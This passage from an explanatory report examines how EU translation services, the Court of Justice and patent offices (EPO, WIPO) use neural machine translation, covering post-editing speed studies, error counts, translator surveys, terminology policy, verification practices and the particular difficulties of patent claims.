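She then applied these speeds to a page of 350 words, of which 44.9% had no match in the translation memory:

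- words without a match: 350 × 0.449 ≈ 157
- time to translate them from scratch: 157 ÷ 0.22 ≈ 714 seconds
- time to post-edit them: 157 ÷ 0.32 ≈ 491 seconds
- saving: about 223 seconds, or just under 4 minutes

(The paper gives the first speed as 0.20 at this point, but its result requires the measured average of 0.22.) The saving is 17% when the rest of the page is included, assuming that stored matches take as long to edit as machine output. An earlier presentation, *A profession in transition* (Stefaniak, 2018), put the gain at about 2.5 minutes a page. That figure predates the neural test and probably refers to the old statistical engine.

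Post-editing took longer than translating from scratch for two of the twelve sentences, and one of these needed fewer edits than any other in the test. It described when importers could use certain licence applications under Article 14(1)(b) of a Commission regulation. To check the machine's version, the translator had to find the regulation, locate the article and compare the published wording in both languages. The machine's version was good, but the translator could confirm this only after doing most of the work. Twelve isolated sentences are too few to establish an average, but this one shows why post-editing can be slow even when few edits are needed.

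### 211 major errors on twenty Slovene pages

The Slovene department adopted the neural engine quickly. In a survey in November 2018, 29 of 43 respondents used machine translation for every or almost every assignment, and all 43 preferred the neural engine to the statistical one, including those who rarely or never used either. Arnejšek and Unk describe how the department checked the machine output in April 2019. Its quality officer took two consecutive pages from each of ten documents, compared the raw output with the final human translation, and marked the differences that counted as errors under DG Translation's rules for freelance work.

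The ten documents had few matches in Euramis, which made them harder than average. The totals below for major errors are sums of the published counts.

| Type of document | Pages | Mistranslations | Omissions | Wrong terms | Other | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legislative | 6 | 42 | 5 | 18 | 21 | 86 |
| Other official | 6 | 16 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 33 |
| General public | 8 | 62 | 5 | 0 | 25 | 92 |

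Half of the 211 errors were in two documents, a technical annex on intelligent transport systems (62) and a children's memory game about flags (44). The annex was mostly tables and abbreviations. On two pages, the engine translated "CA", which stood for "certification authority", in six different ways, including "competent authority" and "competition authority". A Council decision on customs had only 11 major errors and no major mistranslations, so an average number of errors per page would be a poor guide to any of these texts.

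DG Translation's marking tool starts at 100 and deducts points for each error. All ten samples scored below zero, from −34 for the Council decision to −690 for the annex. A freelance translator who delivered such work would fail badly, but eTranslation's output was never meant for delivery. The error count may be too low, because an error left in the final translation did not show up as a difference between that translation and the machine output.

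The department also collected errors that translators had noticed in daily work. The engine turned the city of Christchurch into "Christmas church" and "requirements on SMEs" into requirements *of* SMEs, and it sometimes dropped the word "not". It also invented words, such as "Chiebi Rabi" for "Chief Rabbi". Any reader would question that, but they could miss an inverted requirement because it looks normal.

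According to one report, the engine repeatedly misspelled the Slovene word for "audiovisual", and the department traced this to a single misspelling in the training data. One error in Euramis can therefore affect an engine. This one may have done so because the word was rare in the data.

Most of the major terminology errors in the Slovene sample were in legislative texts, but the sample included only three legislative documents, too few to outweigh the results of a broader study by Stefaniak (2023). According to Prieto Ramos (2024) in *Patterns of Human-Machine Interaction in Legal and Institutional Translation*, that study found large differences between languages but no greater terminological risk in legal acts than in other texts.

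Arnejšek and Unk could not tell how much time, if any, machine translation saved in their department, and could only refer to the French and Finnish figures.

### What Hungarian revisers noticed

Hungarian translators had hardly used machine translation before the neural engine arrived, because the statistical output was too poor to correct. Between June 2018 and January 2019, the department's quality officer interviewed 38 of them about the new system. Lesznyák (2019), in *Hungarian translators’ perceptions of neural machine translation in the European Commission*, reports that their opinions differed so much that the officer sometimes wondered whether they were describing the same tool.

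Segment length was one of the few points on which most translators agreed. They found the machine's output good for short segments and often useless for those over about 30 to 40 words. Some deleted the output for every longer segment without trying to fix it, because working out which parts of a complicated sentence were right took more effort than translating it from scratch. Sentences of 200 words are not uncommon in some EU documents, so this rule excludes a lot of text.

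About half of the translators said they worked faster, though some of these added that they were producing lower-quality work more quickly. The rest were unsure, or thought that the time saved in translation might be lost to extra revision. Nearly half mentioned less typing, and a quarter found it reassuring not to face an empty segment. Others preferred to type because they thought the sentence through as they typed.

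Many translators had changed their methods to guard against fluent errors. Most read the English first and formed a Hungarian sentence in their heads before looking at the machine translation, because they found it hard to disregard a wrong rendering once they had read it. Some then retyped the useful parts instead of pasting them. Lesznyák observes that these people were translating more than post-editing. Their caution probably used up some of the time that machine translation was supposed to save.

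The most worrying comments came from the same translators when they revised colleagues' work. Several said that the drafts they received had got worse. Some said that colleagues who had been reliable for years had suddenly become less accurate. Most were confident that they could recognise machine-translated passages, though only the person who had translated the draft knew whether they were right. These are impressions gathered by a colleague responsible for quality, and nobody compared drafts from before and after 2017. If they are correct, translators saved some of their time by leaving more work to revisers, and neither the French and Finnish study nor the Polish timings would have recorded that extra work.

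### How often institutional translators use it

The interviews and tests all date from the first year or so of neural translation at the Commission. More recently, in 2023, Prieto Ramos surveyed 474 translation professionals from 24 institutions. Each rated how often they post-edited machine output, from 0 (never) through 1 (up to a third of the time) and 2 (about two thirds) to 3 (more than that).

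| Institution | All texts | Legal texts |
|---|---|---|
| European Commission | 2.14 | 1.98 |
| European Parliament | 2.11 | 2.09 |
| Council of the EU | 1.63 | 1.37 |
| United Nations | 2.27 | 2.24 |
| World Trade Organization | 2.65 | 2.24 |
| All respondents | 1.96 | 1.81 |

Use varied widely among respondents. For legal texts, 39% used machine translation more than two thirds of the time, while 18% never used it. Translation memories scored much higher than machine translation, at 2.67 for legal texts. Respondents explained that a memory shows which document a sentence came from, so the translator can judge whether to trust it, whereas machine output comes without a source. One wrote that a machine-translated sentence could be "nigh on perfect" and the next one "utter garbage", with no apparent reason.

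Translators outside the institutions seem to feel much the same. Slator's *Machine Translation Quality and Post Editing Speed Research* reports on another post-editing study, in which professional translators and reviewers clearly preferred even imprecise matches from a translation memory (85 to 94% similar) to machine output. However, they had some trust in machine translation to make texts more consistent, which is nearly the opposite of what Commission translators said.

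The Council's figure is low because its translators often work on amendments to a proposal that the Commission has already translated, and they have to keep the existing wording. A new machine translation of the same sentence would only hinder them. Similarly, one respondent said that within a single legislative document, post-editing was acceptable for the explanatory memorandum, which has no legal effect, but the enacting terms needed a person working from earlier law.

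Seniority made almost no difference to how much translators used machine translation. For legal texts, those with up to five years' experience scored 1.76 and those with at least fifteen scored 1.83. Seniority did affect what they thought of the technology, however. *Embracing New Translation Technologies at International Organizations* (Prieto Ramos, 2025), a second paper from the survey, examined these opinions. Clément-Wilz and colleagues summarise its results, reporting that the more senior groups saw a more negative effect on quality than the less experienced. The senior translators may notice more errors or have higher standards.

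Most respondents saw more advantages than disadvantages. They said that machine translation saved time and let them concentrate on difficult problems. They also saw a higher risk of poor quality and of damage to the target language, and said that unpredictable errors made revision take longer. Machine translation could save time on the whole job even if revision takes longer, but the survey did not measure either effect. People who answer a survey about technology may also use it more, or dislike it more, than those who don't respond. An earlier survey within DG Translation by Rossi and Chevrot, with 89 responses from 15 language departments, also found wide acceptance, but only 37% gave speed as a reason for using machine translation.

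### New terms and language policy

When EU law introduces a new concept, a machine translation engine has no established term to learn. Translators have to decide whether to borrow the English word, adapt a Latin one or create a new one in their own language. Because EU regulations apply directly in national law, the term they choose becomes part of the national legal language. English loanwords tend to be less accepted in Hungarian, Finnish and Estonian than in Dutch and German.

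Somssich (2025), in *Is Artificial Intelligence Capable of Validating Language Policy Choices*, compared eTranslation's suggestions for a few such terms with IATE, the EU's terminology database, and with published legislation.

The clearest failure was eTranslation's German translation of "predictive justice", the use of algorithms to predict court decisions. IATE's German term is *vorausschauende Justiz*, where *Justiz* means the judicial system. eTranslation gave *vorausschauende Gerechtigkeit*, which means something like "forward-looking fairness". English uses "justice" for both senses, and eTranslation used the wrong one, which is an error of meaning as much as a failure to follow a policy.

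The name "AI Watch", which refers to a Commission initiative to monitor national strategies, is a better test of policy. Translators kept the English name in most languages but created new names in Portuguese (*Observatório da Inteligência Artificial*) and Hungarian. eTranslation left the name in English in both. Readers would understand it, but a translator in a hurry might leave it unchanged and so reverse a decision that colleagues had already made.

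Official sources give different Finnish terms for "geo-blocking", where a website shuts out customers from another country. The Finnish version of the 2018 regulation uses a native term, *maarajoitukset*, while the IATE database recommends the loanword *geoblokkaus*. eTranslation did not use the loanword. Whether that counts as a success depends on whether one follows the law or the database, and most translators would follow the law.

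Somssich chose these terms because they were difficult, so they don't show how often eTranslation departs from official usage. She also ran her searches in 2024, before the Commission added the language model. Her more lasting point is that the first translation of a new term often appears in a policy paper, before anyone has thought much about it. A 2012 Commission communication called geo-blocking *geografische Sperre* in German, but the drafters of the later regulation settled on *Geoblocking*. An engine trained on the communication would have kept suggesting the discarded term, and a busy translator might have accepted it.

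She also sees a possible benefit. Human translators are inconsistent too. In EU law, Hungarian translators rejected the Latin word for "pandemic" but accepted the one for "resilience". If a language community first agreed on a policy for such words, developers could train an engine to follow it more consistently than a changing group of translators would.

### Faster drafts and slower checking

In the timing studies, all six Polish translators, all five Finnish ones and three of the five French ones were faster when post-editing machine translation than when translating from scratch. Their times included checking the draft against the original, so the results answer one form of the objection to unpredictable errors, that they make checking so slow that a translator might as well not use the draft. Even in 2018, the machine's draft was useful to most translators on most new sentences.

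The objection holds for some sentences, but it is hard to know which ones before reading them. A rule such as "delete anything over 40 words" is a rough attempt to predict this. HTER can't help because it can only be calculated after editing. It also doesn't measure the time spent checking, and a segment full of legal references may need a long check but no edits.

The studies do not show whether machine translation saves time for DG Translation as a whole, because none of them timed revisers. The Polish estimate is that it saves about four minutes a page. If revisers need four more minutes a page because the drafts contain errors that are harder to spot, as some Hungarian revisers suspected, nothing is saved, while if they need only one more minute, about three minutes are still saved.

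None of them counted the errors left in published texts either. Saving 14% of a translator's time probably doesn't justify missing one more omitted condition a year in a regulation, but it probably does in a newsletter. DG Translation could measure both the time saved and the errors missed by assigning comparable documents at random to be translated with or without machine translation, and timing both the translator and the reviser. A third person, who didn't know which documents had been machine translated, would then have to count the remaining errors. The department already has the documents and a marking scheme, and its quality officers do similar work.

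## The Court of Justice of the European Union

The Court of Justice of the European Union consists of two courts, the Court of Justice and the General Court, which share one translation service. It hears cases in any of 24 languages, but its judges deliberate in French, so the binding version of a judgment is usually a translation. Its lawyer-linguists, who are qualified lawyers as well as translators, work with suggestions from eTranslation and from DeepL Pro, a commercial machine translation service. They decide on the wording themselves, and the institution does not appear to publish any unedited machine translations.

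### Why the binding text is a translation

Many cases begin when a national court asks how to interpret EU law. If a Finnish court sends such a request, Finnish becomes the language of the case. The translation service translates the request into French for the judges and into most other official languages for the member states' governments, which may submit observations. The judges discuss the case and settle the wording of the judgment in French. Lawyer-linguists then translate the judgment into Finnish, and the Finnish version is the authentic text under the rules of procedure.

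The Court of Justice of the European Union chose a single language of deliberation in 1952, partly because deliberations are secret and interpreters would have had to attend them, according to its 2023 book *Multilingualism at the Court of Justice of the European Union*. The Court estimates that this saves about 2 million pages of translation a year.

When a judgment appears in all 24 languages, 23 of the versions are translations from French. When a case is conducted in Finnish, the French text has no priority over the Finnish one, even though the judges approved the French wording. The other versions have less legal force than the language versions of an EU regulation, which are all equally valid. But courts across the EU follow the Court's interpretation, and many of their judges read it in their own language. An error in the Polish version could lead Polish courts to apply a different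 rule from courts in other member states.

The authentic version can also be unclear. After the *Amoena* judgment, the Court received a request to explain which nouns "them", "their" and "they" referred to in one paragraph of the English version. English was the language of the case, so the Court answered by analysing the grammar of the English text. French pronouns often show the gender of the noun they replace, but "they" does not, so a translator can translate every word correctly and still leave the reference unclear. The Court does not attribute the wording to machine translation, but a neural machine translation system could easily produce the same ambiguity.

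Few lawyers can translate directly from Finnish into Portuguese. If the Portuguese unit has nobody who reads Finnish, it translates a Finnish request from the German version. German, English, Spanish, Italian and Polish are "pivot" languages, each serving three to five others. The French unit always translates directly from the original. An error in a pivot version can spread to the translations made from it. To prevent this, a lawyer-linguist from the Finnish unit answers colleagues' questions about Finnish law and rereads the French and German translations.

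### From French draft to finished judgment

Support staff prepare the draft judgment in Trados Studio, an editing program that shows the French text beside the translation. The program compares each segment with the shared translation memory, Euramis, and by default shows stored translations of segments that are at least 65% similar. The Court has built a tool that prioritizes matches from the most relevant documents, such as those in the same case or cited in the draft.

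Where the draft quotes an existing text, the lawyer-linguist has to use the published wording, and an equally accurate alternative counts as a mistake. The Court's book gives the example of a French phrase from a 2014 directive about all member states taking the measures needed to ensure something. Trados Studio returns two English translations, one with "the measures necessary" and the other with "the necessary measures". It marks both as 100% matches, which means only that the French is identical to a stored French segment. Both translations are good, but only one is the correct quotation, and the software can't identify which.

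A match can also be wrong. If the software paired two texts incorrectly when they entered Euramis, the match may be the translation of a different sentence.

According to the Court, the vast majority of the sentences its lawyer-linguists translate are new. For these, the program can suggest a translation from eTranslation or DeepL Pro, which the lawyer-linguist may accept, change or ignore.

A second lawyer-linguist may then revise the translation. The reviser compares it with the French, checks that it is complete and free of legal errors, and marks substantive corrections separately from stylistic improvements. However, the Court wants revisers to concentrate on sensitive or important documents and on the work of less independent colleagues, such as those still in training. An experienced lawyer-linguist's translation of a routine judgment may therefore be published without a second lawyer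 comparing it with the French.

Language editors, formerly called proofreaders, also read texts before publication and sometimes notice that a passage is missing. For the version in the language of the case, the unit adds as many checks as it considers necessary and occasionally consults a judge who is a native speaker, because the judge knows what the court meant to decide, while a reviser has to infer it from the draft.

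### Engines trained on the Court's judgments

eTranslation's first neural engines translated between English and the other official languages, and between German and French. This suited the Commission, which drafts mostly in English, better than a court that drafts in French. At the Court's request, eTranslation's developers trained separate engines exclusively on the case law of the Court of Justice and the General Court. These translate directly between French and each of the other 23 official languages, in both directions.

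The Court reports that these engines reproduce its legal language. Judgments contain many set formulas, for instance in the paragraphs on costs, and a general engine might translate them accurately but in words that the Court never uses. The engines' narrow training probably helps less with incoming documents, because a company's pleading or a Finnish court's description of Finnish tenancy law doesn't read like an EU judgment. DeepL Pro does well in certain language combinations and on less technical legal texts, so it partly complements these engines.

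The engines also tend to repeat the most common term in their training data. If translators have used one equivalent for a term in 95 judgments and another in five, the engine will normally suggest the first, even where the second is right. According to the Court, "forcing" machine translation to use special or minority terminology is impossible.

The German version of EU family law, for example, uses *Sorgerecht* for custody of a child, while Austrian statutes use *Obsorge*. A judgment in an Austrian case may need *Sorgerecht* where it quotes the EU regulation and *Obsorge* where it describes Austrian law, although the French draft uses *droit de garde* for both. If an engine is trained on all the Court's judgments, the EU term will be far more common in its training data.

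The Court made this point before eTranslation introduced glossaries, which solve the problem when one term is right throughout a document. They do not help in the Austrian case, because the correct term changes from one paragraph to the next and the lawyer-linguist has to know which legal system each sentence is about.

### Checking a suggestion as if there were none

On its website, the Court of Justice of the European Union calls neural machine translation "indispensable" but adds that staff must monitor it carefully, especially in texts with legal effects. Many people who read raw machine translations find that they understand enough of the original, but legal translators, the Court says, know that they must examine each segment as critically as if they were translating it from scratch. In its view, the difficult and time-consuming part of legal translation is getting from a rough understanding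 of a text to a full one.

A lawyer-linguist who follows this rule saves typing and some drafting but no legal research. That may still be worthwhile, although in the Commission's timing study even segments that needed no changes took considerable time to check, and those segments did not come from judgments.

The rule is also hard to follow because a wrong rendering tends to stick in the mind, as the Commission's Hungarian translators found. A lawyer-linguist who reads the suggestion first may check whether it is acceptable without considering other readings of the French. A reviser can't tell from the finished text whether the lawyer-linguist considered them.

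The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2023) covers every use of AI at the Court, from search engines to building management. It lists these main risks:

- biased training data could lead to discrimination
- staff could disclose sensitive information by entering it into a cloud service
- a system could produce false information that sounds plausible
- staff could rely on a system too much and lose the skills they would need if it failed
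- departments could adopt tools too fast and ignore the rules on security and data protection
- outsiders could use AI for disinformation and cyberattacks, or corrupt a model by feeding it false data

The strategy is strictest about confidentiality. Draft judgments are secret until delivery, and a leak could move share prices. The Court's IT department therefore required software for all judicial work to run on the Court's own premises, but allowed cloud tools for public information. If DeepL Pro runs on its supplier's servers, this rule would bar its use for draft judgments.

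The Court has since become less strict about the cloud. It has installed Curia AI Brain, its own tool based on large language models, in a European cloud that it chose for its security guarantees. According to the Court's *Annual management report 2025* (2026), the tool serves both judicial and administrative work, and the Court planned to offer it to all staff in 2026. All staff can already use a separate translation and drafting tool, with guidelines on its use. Translation software has thus spread to staff who are not lawyer-linguists and may not be able to check the output.

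The strategy depends on human oversight to guard against plausible errors and over-reliance. To prepare for this, the Court has since 2020 required candidates for lawyer-linguist posts to check the quality of a neural translation as part of the competition. The test shows whether candidates can find errors when they know they are being assessed on it, but not whether they will still find them when they are tired and far into a long, technical judgment.

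### 1.4 million pages a year

The volume of work limits how much checking the Court can do. In 2025 its translation service received 1,404,825 pages, 2.9% more than the year before, and completed 1,385,796, 1.1% more. The backlog grew from 293,112 pages to 313,926, or about twelve weeks' output. Even so, the Court reports that it met its objective of having the language versions of judgments available on the day of delivery.

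Without the savings measures introduced since 2004, the workload would have exceeded 2 million pages. The measures saved over 615,000 pages in 2025:

615,000 ÷ (1,404,825 + 615,000) ≈ 30%

The Court saved these 615,000 pages mainly by selecting and shortening what it translates. It publishes only some judgments in all languages, and others only as extracts. It also limits the length of the Opinions in which its Advocates General advise the judges, and summarises long requests from national courts. Machine translation can shorten the time each remaining page takes, but it does not reduce the number of pages.

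As of 2023, each language unit had between 20 and 57 lawyer-linguists, and budget cuts had reduced the translation service's internal resources. Freelancers have taken on much of the added work. They translated 42% of the pages in 2021, and the number of framework contracts with them rose from 1,425 at the end of 2022 to 1,539 at the end of 2025. The Court can't send them draft judgments before delivery, so its own staff must translate the most sensitive texts to the tightest deadlines. Staff also check the freelancers' work before the Court pays for it.

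In 2025 the Court reviewed the future of legal translation and began looking for an objective way to assess translations produced with neural tools. It had earlier tried to evaluate how much the tools contributed, but found it hard to allow for differences in translators' skill, working conditions and the quality of the final text. The new work is overdue because the Court also wants to shorten translation times, and without a measure of quality it won't know whether faster translations contain more errors.

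### Wright: what is the translation for?

In *Artificial Intelligence in Legal Translation at the Court of Justice*, Susan Wright (2025) asks how much AI the Court could and should use, given its growing workload, restricted budget and duty to keep EU justice functioning. She argues that the answer depends on technical progress, but also on what a translation is meant to achieve, how the Court produces it and how a larger role for AI would affect the staff. She sees AI as limited and unpredictable but thinks it could give people faster access to EU case law in their own languages.

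The main strength of this approach is that it allows different standards for different documents. Speed is also part of fitness for purpose, because a late translation can hold up an entire case. Clément-Wilz and colleagues make a related proposal to classify documents by how much AI should be used for each type.

The Court already does something similar with the annexes to pleadings, which can run to hundreds of pages. It no longer translates long annexes by default. Staff first produce an unedited neural machine translation for internal use and consult a lawyer-linguist who knows the source language. The translation service translates the annex only if someone still needs more.

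The checks on a judgment do not protect against an error at this stage. Suppose a contract in an annex contains an exception that the raw translation omits. The reader sees nothing of interest, so does not ask for a full translation. Consulting a lawyer-linguist helps only if they read the relevant page of the original, which is unlikely if the aim is to avoid reading hundreds of pages. To judge whether the raw translation is good enough, the reader needs to know something about the document's contents, but may have no other source for them.

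Judgments that the Court leaves out of its official reports normally exist only in French and the language of the case. A Latvian lawyer who reads neither language has no official version to use, so a raw machine translation marked as for information only would improve access. The Court's strategy mentions offering the public translation tools through its website or chatbots, but its translation service still produces the published language versions. Eligible users can get a raw translation by using eTranslation's case-law style, but nobody at the Court checks it.

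Wright's concern about staff is now also a practical one. The Court suspended two pilot projects for redesigning its offices to find out first how AI would change its working methods and departments. If AI leads the Court to employ fewer lawyer-linguists, fewer people will be able to check machine translations.

### Monjean-Decaudin: does machine translation make the law less certain?

Sylvie Monjean-Decaudin (2025) is more worried in *Les Enjeux de l’Intelligence Artificielle pour la Traduction Juridique*. She accepts that the EU institutions need neural translation to manage their volume of text, but argues that its growing use poses a further risk to legal certainty, by which she means law that is clear, stable and predictable.

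Her argument begins with a problem that exists even without machine translation. EU law often takes a word from national law and gives it a new definition. For example, a 1993 directive on unfair contract terms has its own definition of "consumer", whatever the word means in each member state. The same word then has two meanings in the national legal vocabulary. Lawyers need stable terms to reason with, while a neural engine finds equivalents from patterns in earlier translations. Because EU rules take effect directly in national legal systems, a translation that uses a term with the wrong associations can unsettle the law as well as the vocabulary.

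Monjean-Decaudin writes mainly about legislation and gives no count of errors, so she explains how the harm could arise but not how often it does. Her argument is only partly convincing for the Court's judgments. When a word has both a national and an EU meaning, it is correct in the translation either way. The ambiguity comes from the legislation, so a reviser cannot remove it by changing the translation. An engine trained on the Court's case law should also choose the established EU term fairly reliably, which makes terminology more stable.

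Her distinction between "vertical" and "horizontal" legal translation is more useful here. Vertical translation puts the law of an international body into the languages of its member states, and horizontal translation carries a text from one national legal system into another. She considers AI better at vertical translation, because horizontal translation requires comparing two legal systems. Translating the Court's judgments is mostly vertical, but a Finnish court's request includes an account of Finnish law, and explaining that law in French poses the same difficulty as horizontal translation. An error there can mislead the judges before they write their judgment, and even a perfect translation of the judgment would not correct it. The Court's best protection is the Finnish lawyer-linguist who rereads the French version.

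The checks are weakest against an error that translators have repeated for years. Euramis and the case-law engine may both return the same slightly wrong term, and a reviser who looks it up in earlier judgments will find it there too, because all three sources contain the same past translations. A lawyer who knows the national law well may still object, but will then have to explain why the new judgment should differ from the earlier ones.

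By 2023, no national court had ever asked the Court about a conflict between versions of its judgments, though such requests might be expected if translations were making the case law seriously uncertain. The Court attributes their absence partly to the quality of its translations and partly to the rule that one version is authentic. This is somewhat reassuring, but a judge who reads only the Polish version has no reason to suspect a conflict. Monjean-Decaudin would like a faster way to neutralise a faulty translation than bringing a case before the Court, and suggests further research on how it might work. Someone would still have to notice the fault first, probably by comparing two versions.

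## Patent Translate and WIPO Translate: reading patents in other languages

Patent Translate, from the European Patent Office (EPO), and WIPO Translate, from the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), are free machine translation services for patents. Both produce raw output for information only. Patent examiners and company patent departments use raw output to decide which documents from China, Japan and Korea need a proper translation, much as the Court of Justice does with annexes. They usually discard an irrelevant document based on the machine translation alone, and tend to pay for a human translation only when a lot depends on the exact wording.

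### Why an examiner has to read foreign patents

A patent office may grant a patent only for an invention that is new worldwide. Prior art is everything made public before the applicant filed, in any language, so a Korean application from 1998 that nobody in Europe has read can defeat a European application filed in 2026. The examiner mainly wants to know what the Korean document discloses about the technology, and whether it still gives anyone legal rights is irrelevant.

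The EPO, which is not an EU institution, works in English, French and German. It grants patents under the European Patent Convention, which has had 40 member states since Moldova joined in June 2026. WIPO, a United Nations agency, does not grant patents. It administers the Patent Cooperation Treaty, under which one international application can lead to patents in many countries. Its PATENTSCOPE database holds tens of millions of patent documents.

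There are too many patent documents for human translators to keep up with. Slator reported in 2017 that Benoît Battistelli, then the EPO's president, had cited a 2013 estimate that translating the available Chinese patent documents into English would take 16,000 person-years.

### From dictionaries to Google

The EPO's first system was rule-based. The office's call for tenders after 2004 attracted only rule-based bids, and it chose a supplier that used Systran, which the Commission also had. *Recent developments in machine translation policy at the European Patent Office* (Artelsmair, 2010) describes how the office and its contractors extracted terms from pairs of translated patents and built a dictionary for each technical field. The German-English dictionaries contained 386,204 entries, counting a term once for each field in which it appeared.

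Translation quality varied widely by language. In the EPO's own test, French-to-English translations scored 4.3 out of 5 for acceptability, on a scale starting at 1, but Italian-to-English translations scored only 2.89. The engine translated Swedish and Portuguese badly even though the office had good dictionaries for both, and the office could find no suitable rule-based engine for Romanian. By 2010 it had concluded that the rule-based approach had reached its limits.

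The EPO then turned to Google. A first deal in November 2010 led to an agreement in March 2011, which Rustici (2011) reported for the Associated Press in *Google in translation pact for European patents*. The EPO got translations for its website, and Google got more than 1.5 million translated documents, plus 50,000 new patents a year, to improve its system. The machine translations were for information and research and did not replace the professional translations required by law. Battistelli also hoped the deal would advance the unitary patent, which disputes over language had delayed for years.

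Patent Translate opened on 29 February 2012, translating between English and six other languages: French, German, Italian, Portuguese, Spanish and Swedish. One EPO article gives the year as 2013, but EIP's *EPO and Google launch patent translation service* (2012), a law firm's notice published on the day of the launch, confirms the earlier date. By the end of 2013, a year ahead of schedule, the service covered 28 European languages as well as Chinese, Japanese, Korean and Russian. The EPO considered adding a language only once the office had several tens of thousands of human translations to train the engine. Europe had such translations partly because many countries required one before a European patent could take effect there.

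The EPO began moving to neural translation in May 2017 with eight languages, including Chinese, Japanese and Korean. Its article for users, *Patent Translate*, reports that the change halved the error rate, but does not explain what the office counted as an error. The article also describes an early translation into Greek that turned a device for picking up bricks into one that made bricks take off and fly. The error was absurd enough to be easy to spot, and the EPO corrected it at once after a Greek user reported it.

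Users made over 15,000 requests a day to Patent Translate in 2016 and over 20,000 by the end of 2017, according to *Language barriers fall*, part of the EPO's annual report for 2017. The later article for users also gives 20,000, so the number seems to have levelled off. These figures include only translations that users request.

### Translation before the search

In 2016 the EPO also began to translate documents in bulk. It started with documents that had no English counterpart in their patent family, the group of applications and patents in different countries that derive from one original application. By mid-2020 it had translated the full text of 46 million patents, and it now translates new ones every day. As a result, people can use English keywords to find Chinese documents in Espacenet, the EPO's free patent database.

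The EPO's examiners also depend on these translations. Their PreSearch tool proposes prior art at the start of a case. Aledo Lopez, the EPO's chief operating officer, explains in *Searching for prior art in the age of AI* that the office translates all documents into English by machine before converting them into vectors, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. The vectors let software find documents with similar content even if they use different words.

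A translation error can therefore do harm before anyone reads the translation, because an examiner can question a strange translation only if the document appears in the search results. For example, the Chinese word *sanreqi* can mean a car's radiator or the heat sink on a computer chip. If the engine translates it as "radiator" throughout a patent on chip cooling, a keyword search for "heat sink" will miss the patent. A vector search is more likely to find it, because the rest of the document is still about chips. PreSearch also follows citations between patents, which don't depend on translation.

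In 2017 the EPO told Slator that Patent Translate used a Google engine trained on the office's own pairs of patents. Requests went through the EPO's servers so that Google could not trace them to a user, which is important to a company whose searches might reveal what it is developing. The EPO does not name a supplier in its reports for 2025, so it is unclear whether Google still provides the engine.

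The EPO's *Digital Transformation Report 2025* describes a new translation component for national patent offices, called the Machine Translation "brick". It is adapted to patent terminology and belongs to the Digital Toolkit, a set of software modules that national offices can build into their own systems for handling applications, from filing to publication. Pilot offices could test the component in 2025, and the EPO's *Key achievements* adds that the first of them were preparing to use it in production in 2026. Austria, Switzerland, Spain and Lithuania have projects under way to adopt parts of the toolkit, and 18 offices have shown interest. Neither report gives quality scores for the component.

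The EPO has also tested an AI assistant inside the system where examiners keep their files. It can summarise, translate and draft, and the examiner has to verify the output. An examiner can check a summary of an English letter by reading the letter, but one who doesn't read Korean has to check a translation from it by finding a colleague who does or comparing it with another machine translation.

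### WIPO Translate and Japan's J-PlatPat

WIPO built its own system from open-source software instead of using a commercial engine. It used statistical translation from 2009 and introduced neural translation in September 2016, at first only from Chinese into English. *WIPO Translate* (Burgy and Murphy, 2017) reports that this engine was trained on 60 million sentences from Chinese patent documents. In its own test, WIPO found the neural engine much better than the statistical one for distant language pairs, and also better than outside services. A year later WIPO extended neural translation to all ten official languages of the Patent Cooperation Treaty.

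According to the user manual, WIPO (2020), the engine was trained only on patents, so it handles technical phrases well but translates "I am" badly, because no patent in its training data contained those words. It uses the technical field to resolve ambiguities. The English word "rope", for instance, becomes *corde* in French if it is made of textile and *câble* if it is made of metal. Users can choose the field or let the software predict it from the text.

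WIPO did not retrain WIPO Translate on the corrections users typed into it. WIPO accepts no liability for the quality of the output, and anyone who disputes this must go to arbitration because WIPO has immunity from national courts.

WIPO now counts 18 languages in an announcement and lists 17 on the service's own page. It puts the volume at 3.5 million words a day, which it compares to 7,000 novels of 100 pages with 500 words each. On those assumptions the right number is 70 novels, or 7,000 pages:

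3,500,000 ÷ (500 × 100) = 70

eTranslation's volume is far larger. However, people outside PATENTSCOPE also use WIPO's software. According to WIPO, its users include the organisation's own translators, national patent offices and other international bodies.

The Japan Patent Office offers free English machine translation on its J-PlatPat website. Ryota Murakami of the office outlined its plans at the *11th Workshop on Patent and Scientific Literature Translation* (2025). The office is compiling bilingual dictionaries and collections of parallel texts for the languages it considers most important, and it publishes its research on whether further training improves the engine.

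### Large archives and 152-word claims

Patents suit machine translation because companies often apply to patent the same invention in several countries, which produces matching texts in different languages for training. One collection, JaParaPat, contains about 350 million pairs of Japanese and English sentences from about 1.4 million pairs of applications. Drafters also reuse stock phrases, so the training data contains many examples of the usual translation of "in a preferred embodiment".

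Two patents in the same family are not necessarily translations of each other. Le, Nonaka and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Dataset for Cross-Lingual Multi-Jurisdiction Patent Drafting*, linked Japanese and US documents from 884,179 families and compared their claims, the numbered sentences that define what a patent protects. In a sample that included both applications and granted patents, 78.3% of the pairs had different numbers of claims, with a median difference of six. Applicants adapt their claims to each country's practice, and examiners often make them narrow the claims before granting a patent. In one family on fuel cells, the first claim of the Japanese application was mostly about sealing the frame, while the first claim of the American one was about how the cells were arranged.

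Patents in the same family can differ from one language to another, so developers have to pick out the sentences that match before they train an engine. The differences can also mislead a reader who treats an English member of the family as a translation. This may not matter much for prior art, because the technical descriptions tend to be closer than the claims. But a company that wants to know what a Japanese patent forbids has to read the Japanese claims, even if only in machine translation.

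Claims are also the hardest part to translate. Each one has to be a single sentence, however much it contains. *Summarization, Simplification, and Generation* (2021), a survey of language technology for patents, cites a study of over 67,000 sets of claims in which the mean sentence length was 55 words, even though the researchers also split sentences at semicolons. In one patent that the survey treats as fairly short, the second claim is 152 words long. The Commission's Hungarian translators often gave up on neural output for sentences much shorter than these. For an example sentence that is too long for the tool to offer good alternatives, WIPO's manual suggests selecting a phrase in the middle to split it up.

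Patent drafters coin technical terms, often by stringing several nouns together. The translation engine has to identify which noun modifies which, and then translate the phrase the same way each time. If it translates the same term as "locking plate" in claim 1 and "retaining plate" in claim 6, the reader may think the invention has two plates.

A few ordinary words have a special effect in patent claims. A claim to a coating "comprising" zinc and resin also covers a coating made of zinc, resin and a pigment. A claim to a coating "consisting of" zinc and resin normally does not, so a competitor could avoid it by adding the pigment. In everyday English the two mean nearly the same thing, and a general translation engine may well translate them interchangeably. An engine trained on patents should do better, because its training data contains many examples of each expression with its usual translation.

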